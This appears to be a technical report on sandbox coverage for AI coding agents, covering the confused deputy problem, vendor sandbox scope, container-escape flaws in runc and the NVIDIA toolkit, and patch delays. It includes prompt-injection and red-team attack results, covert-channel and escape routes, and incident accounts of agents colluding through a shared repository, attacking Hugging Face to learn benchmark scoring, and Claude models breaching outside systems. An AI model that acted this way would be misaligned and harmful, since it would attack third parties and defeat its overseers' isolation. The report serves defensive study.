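The agent tests are the best guide to what a user would experience. OpenClaw, using GPT-6.1 Sol as its model, carried out 12 tasks six times in each configuration. Local work took a third longer, rising from 15.5 to 20.7 seconds, but the whole task took only 7 percent longer because the agent spends most of its time waiting for the model. Adding the log raised the average task time to 95 seconds, about 11 percent longer than under ordinary OpenShell. Most of the time added by the log came from each new encrypted connection waiting about a quarter of a second for the ledger. Abdollahi and colleagues did not check whether the agent's answers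 were correct.

### What Airlock leaves out

Airlock still depends on the hardware, the firmware and everything in the Airlock machine working correctly, including a complete Linux kernel, the supervisor and the file server. OpenSSH's design gave the risky job of reading untrusted data to the unprivileged process. Airlock cannot do that completely, because the supervisor has to read the agent's web requests to check them. A flaw in the code that reads these requests would give a compromised workload a way to attack the enforcer.

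Covert channels, which pass information through something never meant to carry it, such as the timing of an operation, also remain. The workload machine still hands control to the host when it accesses certain simulated device settings. A workload that cooperates with the host could encode data in those accesses, in their timing, or in contention for shared hardware. Airlock reduces the opportunities for this by keeping the two machines' shared memory and most of their signaling away from the host, but Abdollahi and colleagues do not claim to eliminate covert channels. Even if data leaked this way, the agent would still lack the real credentials, which stay in the Airlock machine.

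Airlock's guarantees do not cover physical attacks, flaws in the hardware or firmware, or denial of service. The host schedules both machines, so it can always stop them. Airlock needs an additional system to protect stored files from someone who copies the disk or restores an old version of it. Abdollahi and colleagues have begun to integrate that system.

They also exclude mistakes in the agent's output and misuse of services that the policy allows. For instance, if an operator lets an agent publish to a code-hosting site, the agent can publish the user's private files there. The supervisor would supply the credentials for the upload, and the ledger would permanently record the connection as approved.

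## Helpers and shared services outside the sandbox

Agents do much of their work by sending requests to other programs. Some of those programs run outside the sandbox, on the host or on another company's machines, so the sandbox's limits do not apply to them. An agent can use these programs without breaking out of the sandbox because its policy normally allows the requests.

Coding agents rely on several kinds of helper:

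- A tool server gives the agent extra functions, such as searching a database or updating a bug tracker. Many tool servers use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. As OpenAI's *Model Context Protocol* explains, a tool server can be a local process that the agent application starts, or a service that it reaches at an address.
- A hook is a command that the application runs automatically at a certain event, for instance when the user submits a prompt.
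- An editor extension adds features to the program in which a developer writes code. Editors also start language servers, which find errors and suggest completions.
- A container management service, such as Docker's, creates containers when other programs ask for them.
- A model adapter passes the agent's requests to a language model, and may add the secret key that the model's provider requires.

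When these helpers run on the host, an operator could check every process in the sandbox, connect shells included, and find none of them.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that uses its authority to carry out a request from a program or user that lacks that authority. Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with the example of a compiler that had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. The compiler also let users name a file for debugging output. One user named the system's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it.

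The operating system had checked the write and found that the compiler had permission. The user did not have permission, but the compiler's request did not show that the user had chosen the file. Hardy's solution was to attach the authority to the request, so that the compiler would write its statistics with its own permission and the debugging output with the user's.

A tool server can be in the same position as the compiler. Suppose an operator blocks all network access from an agent's sandbox but connects the agent to a tool server that can change the company's customer database. An attacker hides instructions in a file, the agent reads them, and it asks the server to delete some records. The server deletes them over its own network connection, with its own password, so the attack succeeds even though every limit on the agent has worked.

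Sandboxing the tool server would keep it away from unrelated files, but it would still have access to the database, which it needs to do its job. The operator also has to limit what the server will do for the agent, perhaps by giving the server a read-only database account or by requiring a person to approve each deletion.

The agent can also be the confused deputy. Pirch and colleagues describe a case in which an agent calls a tool it trusts, but an attacker has replaced or redirected that tool. They recommend that agent software fix its list of tools in advance, record each tool's origin and check the arguments of every call. They say NemoClaw does part of this, since it restricts file paths and keeps credentials out of the agent's reach, but an agent in NemoClaw can still register arbitrary tools.

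### Container services and model adapters

When an agent asks Docker to start a container, Docker's service creates the new processes, so they do not descend from the agent. Pirch and colleagues monitored four agents with a program that attached to a single process. Following that process's children would still have missed the containers, so they separately tracked every Docker-related command on the system. For the same reason, a limit that child processes inherit from the agent would not cover the containers.

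Programs send requests to Docker through a socket, a local connection point that appears as a file. Anthropic warns that letting a sandboxed command use Docker's socket effectively gives the command access to the host. The command itself stays restricted, but it can direct Docker, which has far broader permissions.

Docker commands do not work inside the sandbox built into Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Users can exclude particular commands from the sandbox, but those commands then run with the user's full access, and Anthropic advises keeping such exclusions narrow. Another option is to give the agent its own Docker service. According to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, Docker Sandboxes provides one inside a small virtual machine, and containers that the agent starts through it stay inside that machine.

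A model adapter is a deputy by design, because it lets an agent use a model without holding the key. The agent can still misuse the model, for example by running up a large bill. A sandbox also doesn't keep the user's files from the model's provider. Anthropic says that Claude Code sends prompts and the files the model reads to the provider whether or not it runs in a sandbox.

### Sandboxing the commands or the whole application

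Many agent applications sandbox only the shell commands that the model asks for. That is the finding of NVIDIA's AI Red Team, a group that looks for weaknesses in AI systems, in NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*. Hooks, local tool servers and the scripts that come with skills often run outside. On a developer's machine, the processes then look roughly like this:

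```
agent application (the user's full access)
├── shell command (sandboxed)
│   └── processes the command starts (sandboxed)
├── local tool server (not sandboxed)
├── hook (not sandboxed)
└── language server (not sandboxed)
```

Unlike a connect shell, these helpers are children of the agent application. They inherit no limits from it because the application itself runs without them and applies them to each command at launch.

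NVIDIA recommends sandboxing the whole development environment and everything it starts, including hooks, skills and the scripts that launch tool servers. It argues that an application can inspect a command before running it, but cannot monitor or restrict any other program that the command starts. The operating system can restrict every process in the sandbox, however it started.

NVIDIA lists this as a recommendation, one level below the controls it calls mandatory. One mandatory control stops the agent from changing any of the application's configuration files. Those files determine which hooks and tool servers run, so an agent that can edit them can influence programs outside its sandbox. NVIDIA wants this block to hold even when the user would approve the change, and would let users edit the files only by hand.

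The danger extends beyond configuration files. *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes July findings in which trusted software outside the sandbox acted on files that leading coding agents had written.

Protecting the configuration doesn't help if it was already malicious when the developer downloaded the project. NVIDIA lists malicious hooks and tool-server settings from outside sources among the risks that remain after its mandatory controls. Sandboxing the whole application doesn't prevent such a hook from running either, but it would put the hook under the same limits as the agent's commands.

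### IronClaw and NemoClaw

Pirch and colleagues compared IronClaw, which sandboxes tools, with NemoClaw, which sandboxes the whole agent. IronClaw, a rewrite of OpenClaw that prioritizes security, runs the tools it calls directly in WebAssembly, a format for running code in a restricted environment. These tools can reach only the agent's working directory and a list of approved web addresses. Tools that IronClaw reaches through a tool server run outside the restricted environment. Pirch and colleagues say NemoClaw's approach removes most of the concern about unsandboxed helpers.

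They then ran 16 kinds of attack against IronClaw, NemoClaw and two other agents, and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts.

| Tests | IronClaw | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks on sandboxing | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Fetching an arbitrary web address | Succeeded | Blocked |
| Successful attacks on separation between users, skills and memory | 3 of 3 | 5 of 5 |
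| Successful attacks overall | 7 of 12 | 11 of 16 |

(Four of the attacks did not apply to IronClaw, mostly because it has fewer features.)

The web address test supports the case for a boundary around the whole agent. IronClaw has a list of approved addresses for its sandboxed tools, but its agent still fetched an address the attacker chose. NemoClaw, which filters all traffic leaving the sandbox, was the only one of the four to block the attempt. Pirch and colleagues argue that network rules have to cover every channel an agent can use, because an attacker can switch to any channel left uncovered.

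The overall result is less favorable to NemoClaw. Five of its eleven failures were in tests of separation between users, skills and stored memory, such as whether one user could obtain another user's data. These all share one sandbox, so its outer boundary cannot separate them. The two products also differ in many other ways, so the totals are weak evidence about which kind of sandbox is better.

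### Claude Code, Codex and Cursor

Vendors' documentation shows which processes each application's sandbox covers. The table below uses Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code and OpenAI's *Sandbox* and *Agent approvals & security* for its coding agent, Codex. It uses Cursor's own documentation for the code editor Cursor, along with Tech Dev Notes' *Run Modes* (2026), a copy of an earlier version of that documentation. The table also includes Zed, another code editor, because Zed's documentation is unusually explicit about extensions.

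| Application and date | What the sandbox covers | What happens with the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, October 2026 | Shell commands and the processes they start | File and web tools follow permission rules. Hooks, local tool servers and language servers have the user's full access |
| Codex, June 2026 | Built-in file operations, shell commands and the processes they start | Tool-server calls that declare side effects can require approval |
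| Cursor, June and August 2026 | Terminal commands, where possible | In the recommended mode, known-safe calls run and a classifier reviews the others |
| Zed, August 2026 | The agent's terminal and web-fetch tools | Other tools follow permission settings. The editor, its extensions and its language servers are outside |

Claude Code has separate rules for sandboxed commands and for its own tools, and they are easy to misread. A user can forbid sandboxed commands to read a file, but Anthropic notes that this setting does not stop Claude Code's own file-reading tool. Likewise, the list of domains that commands may contact does not limit the tool that fetches web pages. To keep the agent away from a file or domain altogether, a user has to restrict both the commands and the tools.

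Codex's sandbox covers more than Claude Code's because it applies to file operations as well as commands. It is also on in the default mode, whereas Claude Code's is off until the user turns it on. If Claude Code's sandbox cannot start, perhaps because a required program is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without it. A setting makes Claude Code refuse to start instead. OpenShell offers the same choice between best effort and failing closed for Landlock.

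Anthropic states that Claude Code's sandbox is for shell commands, so an unsandboxed hook is outside its scope by design. The hook is not a coverage gap for someone who wants fewer approval prompts during everyday work, but it is one for someone who leaves an agent running overnight and relies on the sandbox to contain everything the agent starts. Anthropic says the shell sandbox alone is not sufficient for fully unattended runs.

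### Approval in place of a boundary

Most of these applications require a person or an automated check to approve each action outside the sandbox. This approval is needed for a call to begin, but it doesn't restrict what the helper can do once it has started.

In Codex, a tool-server call always needs approval if the tool's own description marks it as destructive. This is a sensible default, but it depends partly on those descriptions being accurate. OpenAI can route approval requests to a second AI model instead of to the user, and if that review fails or times out, the action does not go ahead. Codex also requires users to review and trust a hook before it first runs, unless an administrator manages the hook centrally, according to OpenAI's documentation from May 2026.

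NVIDIA warns that users who see many approval prompts begin to accept them without reading. It also warns that an application should never remember an approval for a dangerous action, because an attacker can reuse it later. But asking for approval every time adds prompts, which makes users more likely to stop reading them. A wider sandbox reduces this problem because fewer actions need approval.

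Some tool servers are outside any sandbox the user controls. OpenAI distinguishes between servers that Codex's software contacts from the user's environment and servers that OpenAI's service contacts directly. Firewall rules around the user's environment apply only to connections that start there, so they don't affect a connection between OpenAI's machines and a tool server elsewhere. To limit that server, the user has to restrict its permissions or disconnect it.

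### What a larger boundary costs

Anthropic offers a separate program, the sandbox runtime, that encloses all of Claude Code along with its file tools, hooks and local tool servers. It uses the same operating-system features as the shell sandbox, and as of November 2026 it was still a research preview. Containers and virtual machines also enclose all of these but take more work to set up.

A sandbox around the whole application has to allow the access the application needs. Under Anthropic's instructions for the runtime, Claude Code gets write access to its own configuration and network access to the model's provider. Commands run inside the sandbox get that access too. A sandbox around a single command can be much tighter, since a test suite, for instance, may need nothing beyond the project folder.

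Users can combine the two by putting a wide boundary around the application and a narrower one around each command. Anthropic suggests this for Claude Code in a container or virtual machine. In a container without special privileges, however, the inner sandbox works only in a weaker mode that lets commands see information about other processes. Anthropic advises using that mode only if the container already provides the isolation the user needs.

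Codex has a similar difficulty, because some containers block the kernel features that its sandbox uses. In those containers, OpenAI recommends turning off Codex's sandbox and relying on the container for isolation. The container then holds both the project's code and Codex's login credentials, with no boundary between them. OpenAI warns that a malicious project could steal the credentials, and recommends this setup only for trusted projects.

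The larger boundary can also have gaps that appear after a session starts. On Linux, Anthropic's runtime selects the sensitive files to protect at startup, so it may miss files that appear later, such as those in a newly downloaded project. Anthropic advises users to block writes to the configuration that Claude Code loads, because a later session might run outside the runtime. It also advises them to review whatever an unattended session has created.

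### A shared package repository at OpenAI

Helpers can also connect sandboxes to one another. In July 2026, OpenAI tested tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a known software flaw. The agents ran in separate sandboxes and, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), were meant to be fully isolated from one another. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days to examine what happened.

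The agents could all install software packages from one shared copy of Artifactory, a package repository that OpenAI ran for them. As METR understands it, Artifactory is not explicitly designed to keep its users' activity separate. Agents could therefore notice one another's package installations even before any of them tried to communicate.

METR concluded that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unsanctioned message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their main motive seemed to be finding out how the benchmark's automatic scoring worked.

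An agent could use the board with only the minimal permissions needed to install packages, so stricter permissions for individual agents would have had to block package installation. To keep the agents apart and still let them install packages, OpenAI would have needed a repository that separates its users, or a separate repository for each sandbox. In general, checking each sandbox on its own can confirm that its agent is allowed to use the repository but miss prohibited communication between agents, because a ban on communication is a rule about all the sandboxes together.

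The agents could find one another through the shared repository, but this doesn't explain why they attacked another company. METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognized it was outside their assigned tasks. The agents that first looked for ways to cheat had usually been given tasks that errors in the benchmark made impossible. A missing boundary, faulty tasks and the agents' own decisions all contributed, and fixing one would not fix the others.

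METR's account is probably reliable on the broad course of events but less so on exact figures. METR had over a thousand full transcripts, but it had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable, and its data missed a small part of the activity. It did not examine OpenAI's planned fixes.

### An open network path in Anthropic's evaluations

In four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026, Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines connected. According to Anthropic's July report, neither Anthropic nor the partner knew this at the time.

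The statement in the instructions described the isolation that Anthropic assumed, but nothing in the system enforced that isolation. Anthropic also had trouble working out afterwards where the assumption had failed. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. That search missed some others with internet access, including the fourth incident.

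In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. In its September assessment, it said it should not have relied so heavily on those statements. It now attributes the models' conduct to two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task.

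Anthropic still believes that the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. That is compatible with also blaming the models' behavior, because each incident required both an open path and a model that used it. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise, partly because the misconfiguration made the company reachable from the exercise network.

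Anthropic later ran several models in a simulated test with a similar misconfiguration, and the results give some idea of how much the model matters. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the incident that concerned Anthropic most, was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. All three faced the same misconfiguration, so the difference came from the models. Anthropic is cautious about applying these rates to real systems because the test was a simulation. Anthropic was also studying its own models, though METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

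In August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during one of its tests. The testers had given the model internet access on purpose, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Fixing the misconfiguration would have closed the path in Anthropic's four incidents, but the network in the UK test was working as the testers intended.

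## Container runtime flaws and fixes that pass through several vendors

The container runtime normally needs root privileges on the host to create a container or start another process in one, so a flaw in the runtime can let an attacker escape the container even if every limit inside it works.

The runtime uses that authority when it prepares a container, opening and mounting files from an image that a stranger may have built. If one of those files isn't what the runtime's code expects, the runtime can apply its authority to the wrong target. This makes it a possible confused deputy, like the compiler that overwrote the billing file.

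### Three flaws in runc

Docker and many other products use a program called runc to create containers. In November 2025, *runc container breakouts via procfs writes* (Sarai, 2025) announced fixes for three flaws that could each lead to a full container escape.

| Flaw | Assumption that failed | Affected versions |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-31133 | The empty device file that runc places over sensitive kernel files is genuine | All known versions |
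| CVE-2025-52565 | The terminal device that runc attaches as the container's console is genuine | 1.0.0-rc3 and later |
| CVE-2025-52881 | A security label that runc writes for a process goes to the right kernel file | All known versions |

Versions 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3 of runc fix all three flaws. Considering runc alone, Sarai rates the severity of each flaw at 7.3 out of 10, but expects a much higher score for a networked system such as Docker or Kubernetes. OSV, a public vulnerability database, lists one of Red Hat's updates for the same flaws with a score of 8.2 on an older version of the scale (*RHSA-2025:20957*, 2025).

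The masking flaw, CVE-2025-31133, is in how runc hides kernel settings that Linux presents as files. Some of these settings affect the whole host, so runc covers the sensitive files with an empty device taken from the container. It did not check that the device was really the empty one. If the device was missing, runc deliberately ignored the error and left the files uncovered, much as OpenShell's best-effort handler once started sandboxes without Landlock.

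The labeling flaw, CVE-2025-52881, can create a coverage gap even if no process escapes the container. AppArmor and SELinux restrict a process according to its label, which runc sets by writing to a kernel file. If that write goes to another file where it has no effect, the process runs without its intended label. In the more serious form, the misdirected write changes a setting that affects the host.

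runc's developers had already fixed an earlier form of the labeling flaw in 2019. Their fix checked that runc was writing to a kernel file, but not that it was the correct one. According to Sarai, they knew about this weakness and were working on a more thorough repair when the new report arrived. They then reviewed every place where runc writes to a file and found no more problematic writes.

All three attacks require starting a container with custom mount settings, which an untrusted image or build file can supply. An agent that only runs commands in an existing sandbox therefore couldn't use them directly. An agent that can build or start containers through a runc-based service might be able to, and the damage would be to the machine running that service.

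Running a container in a user namespace where the host's root user doesn't exist, or running its processes as an ordinary user, helps against the masking and console flaws. In both cases, file permissions stop the container from writing to the dangerous kernel files. OpenShell's current design already runs the whole workload as an ordinary user.

AppArmor and SELinux cannot stop the full version of the labeling flaw, because runc does the writing and generally has enough privilege to write to any of these kernel files. The limits on the container's processes don't apply to the runtime that starts them. Sarai recommends rootless containers, in which runc has fewer privileges.

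Checking runc's version may not be enough on a host that uses another runtime. Sarai believed that two alternatives, crun and youki, had similar flaws and that their developers were preparing patches. Podman can use crun, so an operator has to find out which runtime a host uses before comparing version numbers. LXC, another container system, seemed to have similar bugs, but its developers do not count such escapes as security issues, because they consider any container without a user namespace fundamentally insecure.

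### An incomplete fix in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit

The NVIDIA Container Toolkit gives containers access to the host's GPUs. According to NVIDIA's spring 2026 project description for OpenShell, operators must install the toolkit on the host to give a sandbox GPU access. Like runc, the toolkit handles files from the container while running with privileges on the host.

In September 2024, NVIDIA fixed CVE-2024-0132, a serious flaw in its Container Toolkit. The toolkit checked a file and used it later without confirming that it hadn't changed. CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2024-104* (2024) warned that an attacker could escape a container and take complete control of the host, and strongly recommended upgrading to version 1.16.2.

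In February 2025, *CVE-2025-23359* (Yupeng, 2025) described a way around the September fix. The toolkit mounts certain library files from the container, and its code still relied on those files actually being there. The fix had blocked some but not all cases in which a path led outside the container, so a container could still gain read access to directories on the host.

| | CVE-2024-0132 | CVE-2025-23359 |
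|---|---|---|
| Severity | 9.0 | 8.3 |
| Affected toolkit versions | Up to 1.16.1 | Up to 1.17.3 |
| Fixed toolkit version | 1.16.2 | 1.17.4 |
| Fixed version of GPU Operator, which manages GPU software on Kubernetes | 24.6.2 | 24.9.2 |

There is good evidence that CVE-2025-23359 came from an incomplete fix for CVE-2024-0132. Wiz, a security company that worked with NVIDIA on the original flaw, reports that NVIDIA's security team found the first patch incomplete, which is why Wiz had withheld technical details. Trend Micro's *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data* also reports that the September update did not fully fix the flaw.

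An operator who installed version 1.16.2 in October 2024 had therefore followed the official advice and still had a vulnerable toolkit. A check for "1.16.2 or later" would have passed for months while the problem remained, because it confirmed that NVIDIA's fix was installed without testing whether the fix worked.

The Hacker News (2025) reported that version 1.17.4 of the toolkit was still affected if an administrator had turned on an optional feature, so two hosts running that version could differ in whether they were vulnerable. Later in 2025, Wiz described another container escape flaw in the toolkit and advised users to install version 1.17.8.

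Yupeng lists CDI mode, which uses a standard way of describing devices to container software, as a temporary protection for hosts that could not upgrade. According to its project description, OpenShell uses CDI when available and otherwise uses Docker's own method for requesting GPUs. OpenShell appeared about a year after version 1.17.4, so which method it uses should matter only on hosts with an outdated toolkit.

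A version number can also make a repaired program look vulnerable. Sarai supplied runc's fixes as patches that vendors could apply to versions 1.2.7, 1.3.2 and 1.4.0-rc.2, and a Linux distribution that applied them might have kept the old version number. To tell whether a distribution's copy of runc has been fixed, an operator needs the distribution's security notice as well as runc's.

### How long a fix takes to arrive

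runc's developers sent their advisory to a security mailing list on October 16, 2025, and made it public on November 5. This gave vendors about three weeks to prepare. Ubuntu's *USN-7851-1* (2025) is dated November 4, so Ubuntu's fix was ready at about the time of the public announcement.

Red Hat published one update on November 8, according to OSV's *RHSA-2025:19927* (2025), and another on November 12. AlmaLinux, a distribution compatible with Red Hat's, released corresponding fixes under the same numbers. AlmaLinux's *[ALSA-2025:19927] Important* (2025) came two days after Red Hat's notice, and AlmaLinux's *[ALSA-2025:20957] Important* (2025) came after seven days.

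| Event | Date in 2025 | Days from the public runc release |
|---|---|---|
| runc's developers notify the mailing list | October 16 | 20 before |
| Ubuntu publishes its update | November 4 | 1 before |
| runc's developers release the fixed versions | November 5 | 0 |
| Red Hat publishes update 19927 | November 8 | 3 after |
| AlmaLinux publishes update 19927 | November 10 | 5 after |
| Red Hat publishes update 20957 | November 12 | 7 after |
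| AlmaLinux publishes update 20957 | November 19 | 14 after |
| Ubuntu corrects its update | November 24 | 19 after |

For users who needed AlmaLinux's later update, the fix took two weeks to get from runc's developers to the distribution. These dates show only when a fix became available, and a particular host wasn't safe until its operator installed it.

One reason operators sometimes wait to install a fix is that it can break something that used to work. Ubuntu's *USN-7851-2* (2025) corrects an earlier update because the new runc release had done this. Sarai describes similar trouble before the public release. An early version of the fix retried certain file lookups up to 32 times and then refused to start the container, which could happen by chance on a busy machine. Sarai put the worst-case failure rate at around 3 percent, based on very aggressive tests on a 16-core laptop. The public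 release allowed more retries, but the early patches that some vendors received did not.

Updating runc does nothing for a container already running, because runc sets up the mounts and labels when it starts the container's processes. An operator who suspects that something went wrong during setup has to replace the container with one created by the fixed version.

### From OpenShell to NemoClaw

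The runc fixes came out before OpenShell and NemoClaw were publicly available, so their release dates don't show how long a fix takes to get from OpenShell to NemoClaw users. An OpenShell fix usually reaches those users when NemoClaw adopts an OpenShell version that contains it.

OpenShell's developers release new versions very often. PyPI (2026), the standard index for Python software, lists 27 OpenShell releases between March 16 and April 23, 2026, which is nearly one every weekday. NemoClaw pins OpenShell, meaning that each NemoClaw release specifies the version or range of versions it will use. The NemoClaw announcement by ericksoa, in *NemoClaw v0.0.39 release*, and NVIDIA's later release notes give these pins:

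| NemoClaw release | OpenShell version |
|---|---|
| v0.0.39 | The 0.0.37 range |
| v0.0.74 | 0.0.72 |
| v0.0.85 | 0.0.85 |
| v0.0.124 | 0.0.116 |

NemoClaw and OpenShell number their releases separately, so the match at 0.0.85 is a coincidence. NemoClaw's pins have also become stricter. Version 0.0.39 accepted a range of OpenShell versions, and NVIDIA's notes for v0.0.74 describe pins for OpenShell's release files and supervisor image. In v0.0.85, NVIDIA pinned the archives, manifests, programs and supervisor image to fixed identities that its developers had reviewed. NemoClaw also validates each archive before unpacking it.

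Pinning the OpenShell version prevents an untested version from breaking a sandbox. In *Upgrading OpenShell independently breaks NemoClaw sandbox*, a user described that problem, gave the example of OpenShell 0.0.8 with a NemoClaw release that needed 0.0.7, and asked NVIDIA to document which versions work together. The pin also delays security fixes until NVIDIA's developers adopt a newer OpenShell version. A user who upgrades OpenShell alone to get a fix sooner may end up with an untested combination.

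That delay is hard to measure from public records. For example, NVIDIA's NemoClaw notes don't name the first OpenShell release that contains alangou's change to the bounding set. Operators could work out the delay if release notes listed the security fixes gained with each new pin.

Even after NemoClaw adopts a fix, existing sandboxes may not have it. In v0.0.137, NVIDIA added patched system libraries to its sandbox images, but existing sandboxes keep their old images until someone rebuilds them, even if the operator has updated the NemoClaw command-line tool.

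Rebuilding a sandbox may not give it a patched library if its image was chosen by digest. NemoClaw records the digest and uses the same image for every rebuild. Its upgrade command lists these sandboxes as pinned instead of rebuilding them automatically. To get the patch, the operator has to choose a newer image from its publisher.

The action an operator has to take therefore depends on which layer contained the flaw:

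| Where the flaw is | Who supplies the fix | What the operator has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | Usually the Linux distribution | Install the new kernel and restart the host |
| runc | The Linux distribution or the container software's vendor | Update the host, then replace any suspect containers |
| NVIDIA Container Toolkit | NVIDIA | Update the host and check the toolkit's settings |
| OpenShell | NVIDIA | Install a NemoClaw release that pins a fixed version |
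| NemoClaw's own sandbox image | NVIDIA | Update NemoClaw and rebuild each sandbox |
| An image chosen by digest | The image's publisher | Select a newer digest and create a new sandbox |

Updating NemoClaw does not normally update the runtime on the host. One exception is NVIDIA's express setup for the DGX Station, a desktop AI computer. Since v0.0.85, this setup can install reviewed versions of the GPU driver, Docker and the Container Toolkit, and it stops if it finds unsupported versions. In the notes for that release, NVIDIA still classed DGX Station support as deferred, pending end-to-end testing on real hardware.

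### What the image digest check proves

NemoClaw also checks the sandbox image before it creates a standard sandbox through OpenShell's Docker driver. An image usually has a tag, such as "latest", which its publisher can move to different contents, whereas a digest always identifies one exact image. NVIDIA says the check covers the images for OpenClaw, Hermes and Deep Agents Code together, even if the operator wants only one of them.

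NemoClaw refuses to create the sandbox if the set is incomplete, mixes images from different publications, includes an image that could change, or is for the wrong type of machine. NVIDIA doesn't explain why NemoClaw checks all three agents, but the check would catch a partly finished publication. If NemoClaw cannot reach the catalog or registry to identify the images, it also stops rather than building a replacement itself.

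The digest check fails closed, so it is stricter than NemoClaw's best-effort setting for Landlock. NemoClaw applies a similar rule to base images, the starting layers for other images. An operator can replace the base image only with an official image identified by digest or one that the same operation built and pinned locally.

If the catalog is authentic, the check proves that the sandbox will start from the image NVIDIA published. An attacker cannot substitute another image under the same name, and the operator cannot accidentally combine images from two publications. The check also makes problems easier to investigate, because two operators with the same digest know they started with the same files.

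The digest check doesn't prove that those files are free of flaws, that the host's runtime is up to date, or that any limit applies once the sandbox is running. For example, a sandbox can pass the check and still have no cap on open files in connect shells. NVIDIA's own hardening page describes both the check and the missing cap.

When an operator supplies a publisher's image by digest, NemoClaw checks more than the image's identity. Among other things, it verifies that the image is for the right platform, has a non-root user and uses the expected working directory. The non-root user helps against flaws like runc's masking flaw. But these are settings in the image, and only a test of the running sandbox can show which user and limits each process has.

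Operators can also build a sandbox from their own Dockerfile, a file of instructions for building an image. NVIDIA requires them to choose this option explicitly and review the complete image themselves. The runc flaws make that review more important because Sarai warns that a malicious Dockerfile could exploit them during the build, before any sandbox exists.

### User namespaces and GPUs

The parts of a stack can all be genuine and up to date without having been tested together. For example, NVIDIA states that nobody has verified that user namespaces in OpenShell work with NVIDIA's device plugin, which makes GPUs available to Kubernetes. NVIDIA specifies that OpenShell logs a warning if a sandbox uses both.

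User namespaces depend on software from several suppliers. To use them, OpenShell needs Kubernetes 1.33 or later, Linux 5.12 or later, and a container runtime that supports the feature, such as containerd 2.0. The feature remained in beta until Kubernetes 1.36. A cluster can meet all these requirements and still be in the unverified category because of its GPUs.

User namespaces are one of Sarai's main protections against runc's masking and console flaws, and GPU sandboxes add another privileged component to container setup. Operators of GPU clusters therefore have a strong reason to want user namespaces, but NVIDIA recommends them only for clusters without GPUs until the operator has tested GPU workloads separately.

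The unverified combination may work, the GPU may be unavailable, or there may be a less obvious fault. An operator could test it on a spare machine by checking that the GPU works and that root in the container maps to an unprivileged user on the host. A successful result would apply only to the versions tested, so an update to Kubernetes, the runtime, the kernel or NVIDIA's plugin would be a reason to repeat the test.

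## Checking coverage from end to end

A test on a spare machine covers one set of versions and usually one way of starting a process, so checking a whole stack takes many tests. A coverage table records the measured results and shows which are missing. It has a row for each way a process can start and a column for each limit. Each platform needs its own table, because Docker, Podman, Kubernetes and virtual machines apply limits differently.

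### The size of the table

Let E be the set of start paths, C the limits and D the platforms. A designer may want some limits only for the agent, so not every combination is required. If R is the set of required combinations, then:

```
R ⊆ E × C × D
result(e, c, d) = enforced, not enforced, or unknown
Coverage holds if result(e, c, d) = enforced for every (e, c, d) in R
```

If a required limit is not enforced, the sandbox has a coverage gap. If it is unknown whether the limit is enforced, there may be a gap, and nobody can yet claim that the limits cover the sandbox.

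For OpenShell, mjamiv's first proposal for the process cap named four start paths: the main workload, single commands over SSH, interactive terminals (such as connect shells) and file transfers. NVIDIA's *Sandbox Compute Drivers* lists four drivers. An operator might care about six limits: the number of processes, open files, capabilities, file access, system calls and network access. If all of them are required everywhere, the table has

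```
4 start paths × 6 limits × 4 drivers = 96 cells
```

An individual operator has to check only 24 of the 96 cells, because each OpenShell gateway used only one driver as of June 2026. One process can test all six limits, so four test processes are enough for an operator and 16 are enough for all 96 cells. OpenShell's developers would still need to automate the work, because testing every cell for each of their 27 releases between mid-March and late April 2026 would have produced 2,592 results.

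A single limit accounts for 16 of the 96 cells, one for each start path on each driver. How many mechanisms have to work depends on where OpenShell applies the limit:

| | Applied once per driver | Applied on each start path |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanisms that have to work | 4 | 16 |
| Cells to test | 16 | 16 |

A limit on each container's cgroup belongs in the middle column. OpenShell's removal of capabilities belongs in the last column, because it has to succeed for every new process. The start paths share one function to remove capabilities, but a platform can stop shared code from working, as happened with the Podman driver.

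Fewer mechanisms leave fewer places for a mistake, but every start path still needs its own test, because only that test would reveal that a process could start outside the cgroup. Fewer mechanisms do make failures easier to find. If the Docker driver never sets a group limit, all four Docker cells fail, so testing any one of them reveals the problem. But if OpenShell omits a limit only for file transfers, only the file transfer test can reveal it.

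### What NVIDIA's documentation fills in

For a sandbox that OpenShell manages, NVIDIA's hardening page, as of December 2026, gives these answers:

| Start path | NemoClaw's cap of 512 processes | NemoClaw's cap of 65,536 open files | Capability limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main workload | Applies | Applies | OpenShell enforces them |
| Single command | Not documented | Not documented | OpenShell enforces them |
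| Connect shell | Does not apply | Does not apply | OpenShell enforces them |
| File transfer | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented |

"Not documented" means only that the hardening page does not address the combination, so the limit may or may not apply. A single command might have different caps from a connect shell, even though both arrive over SSH.

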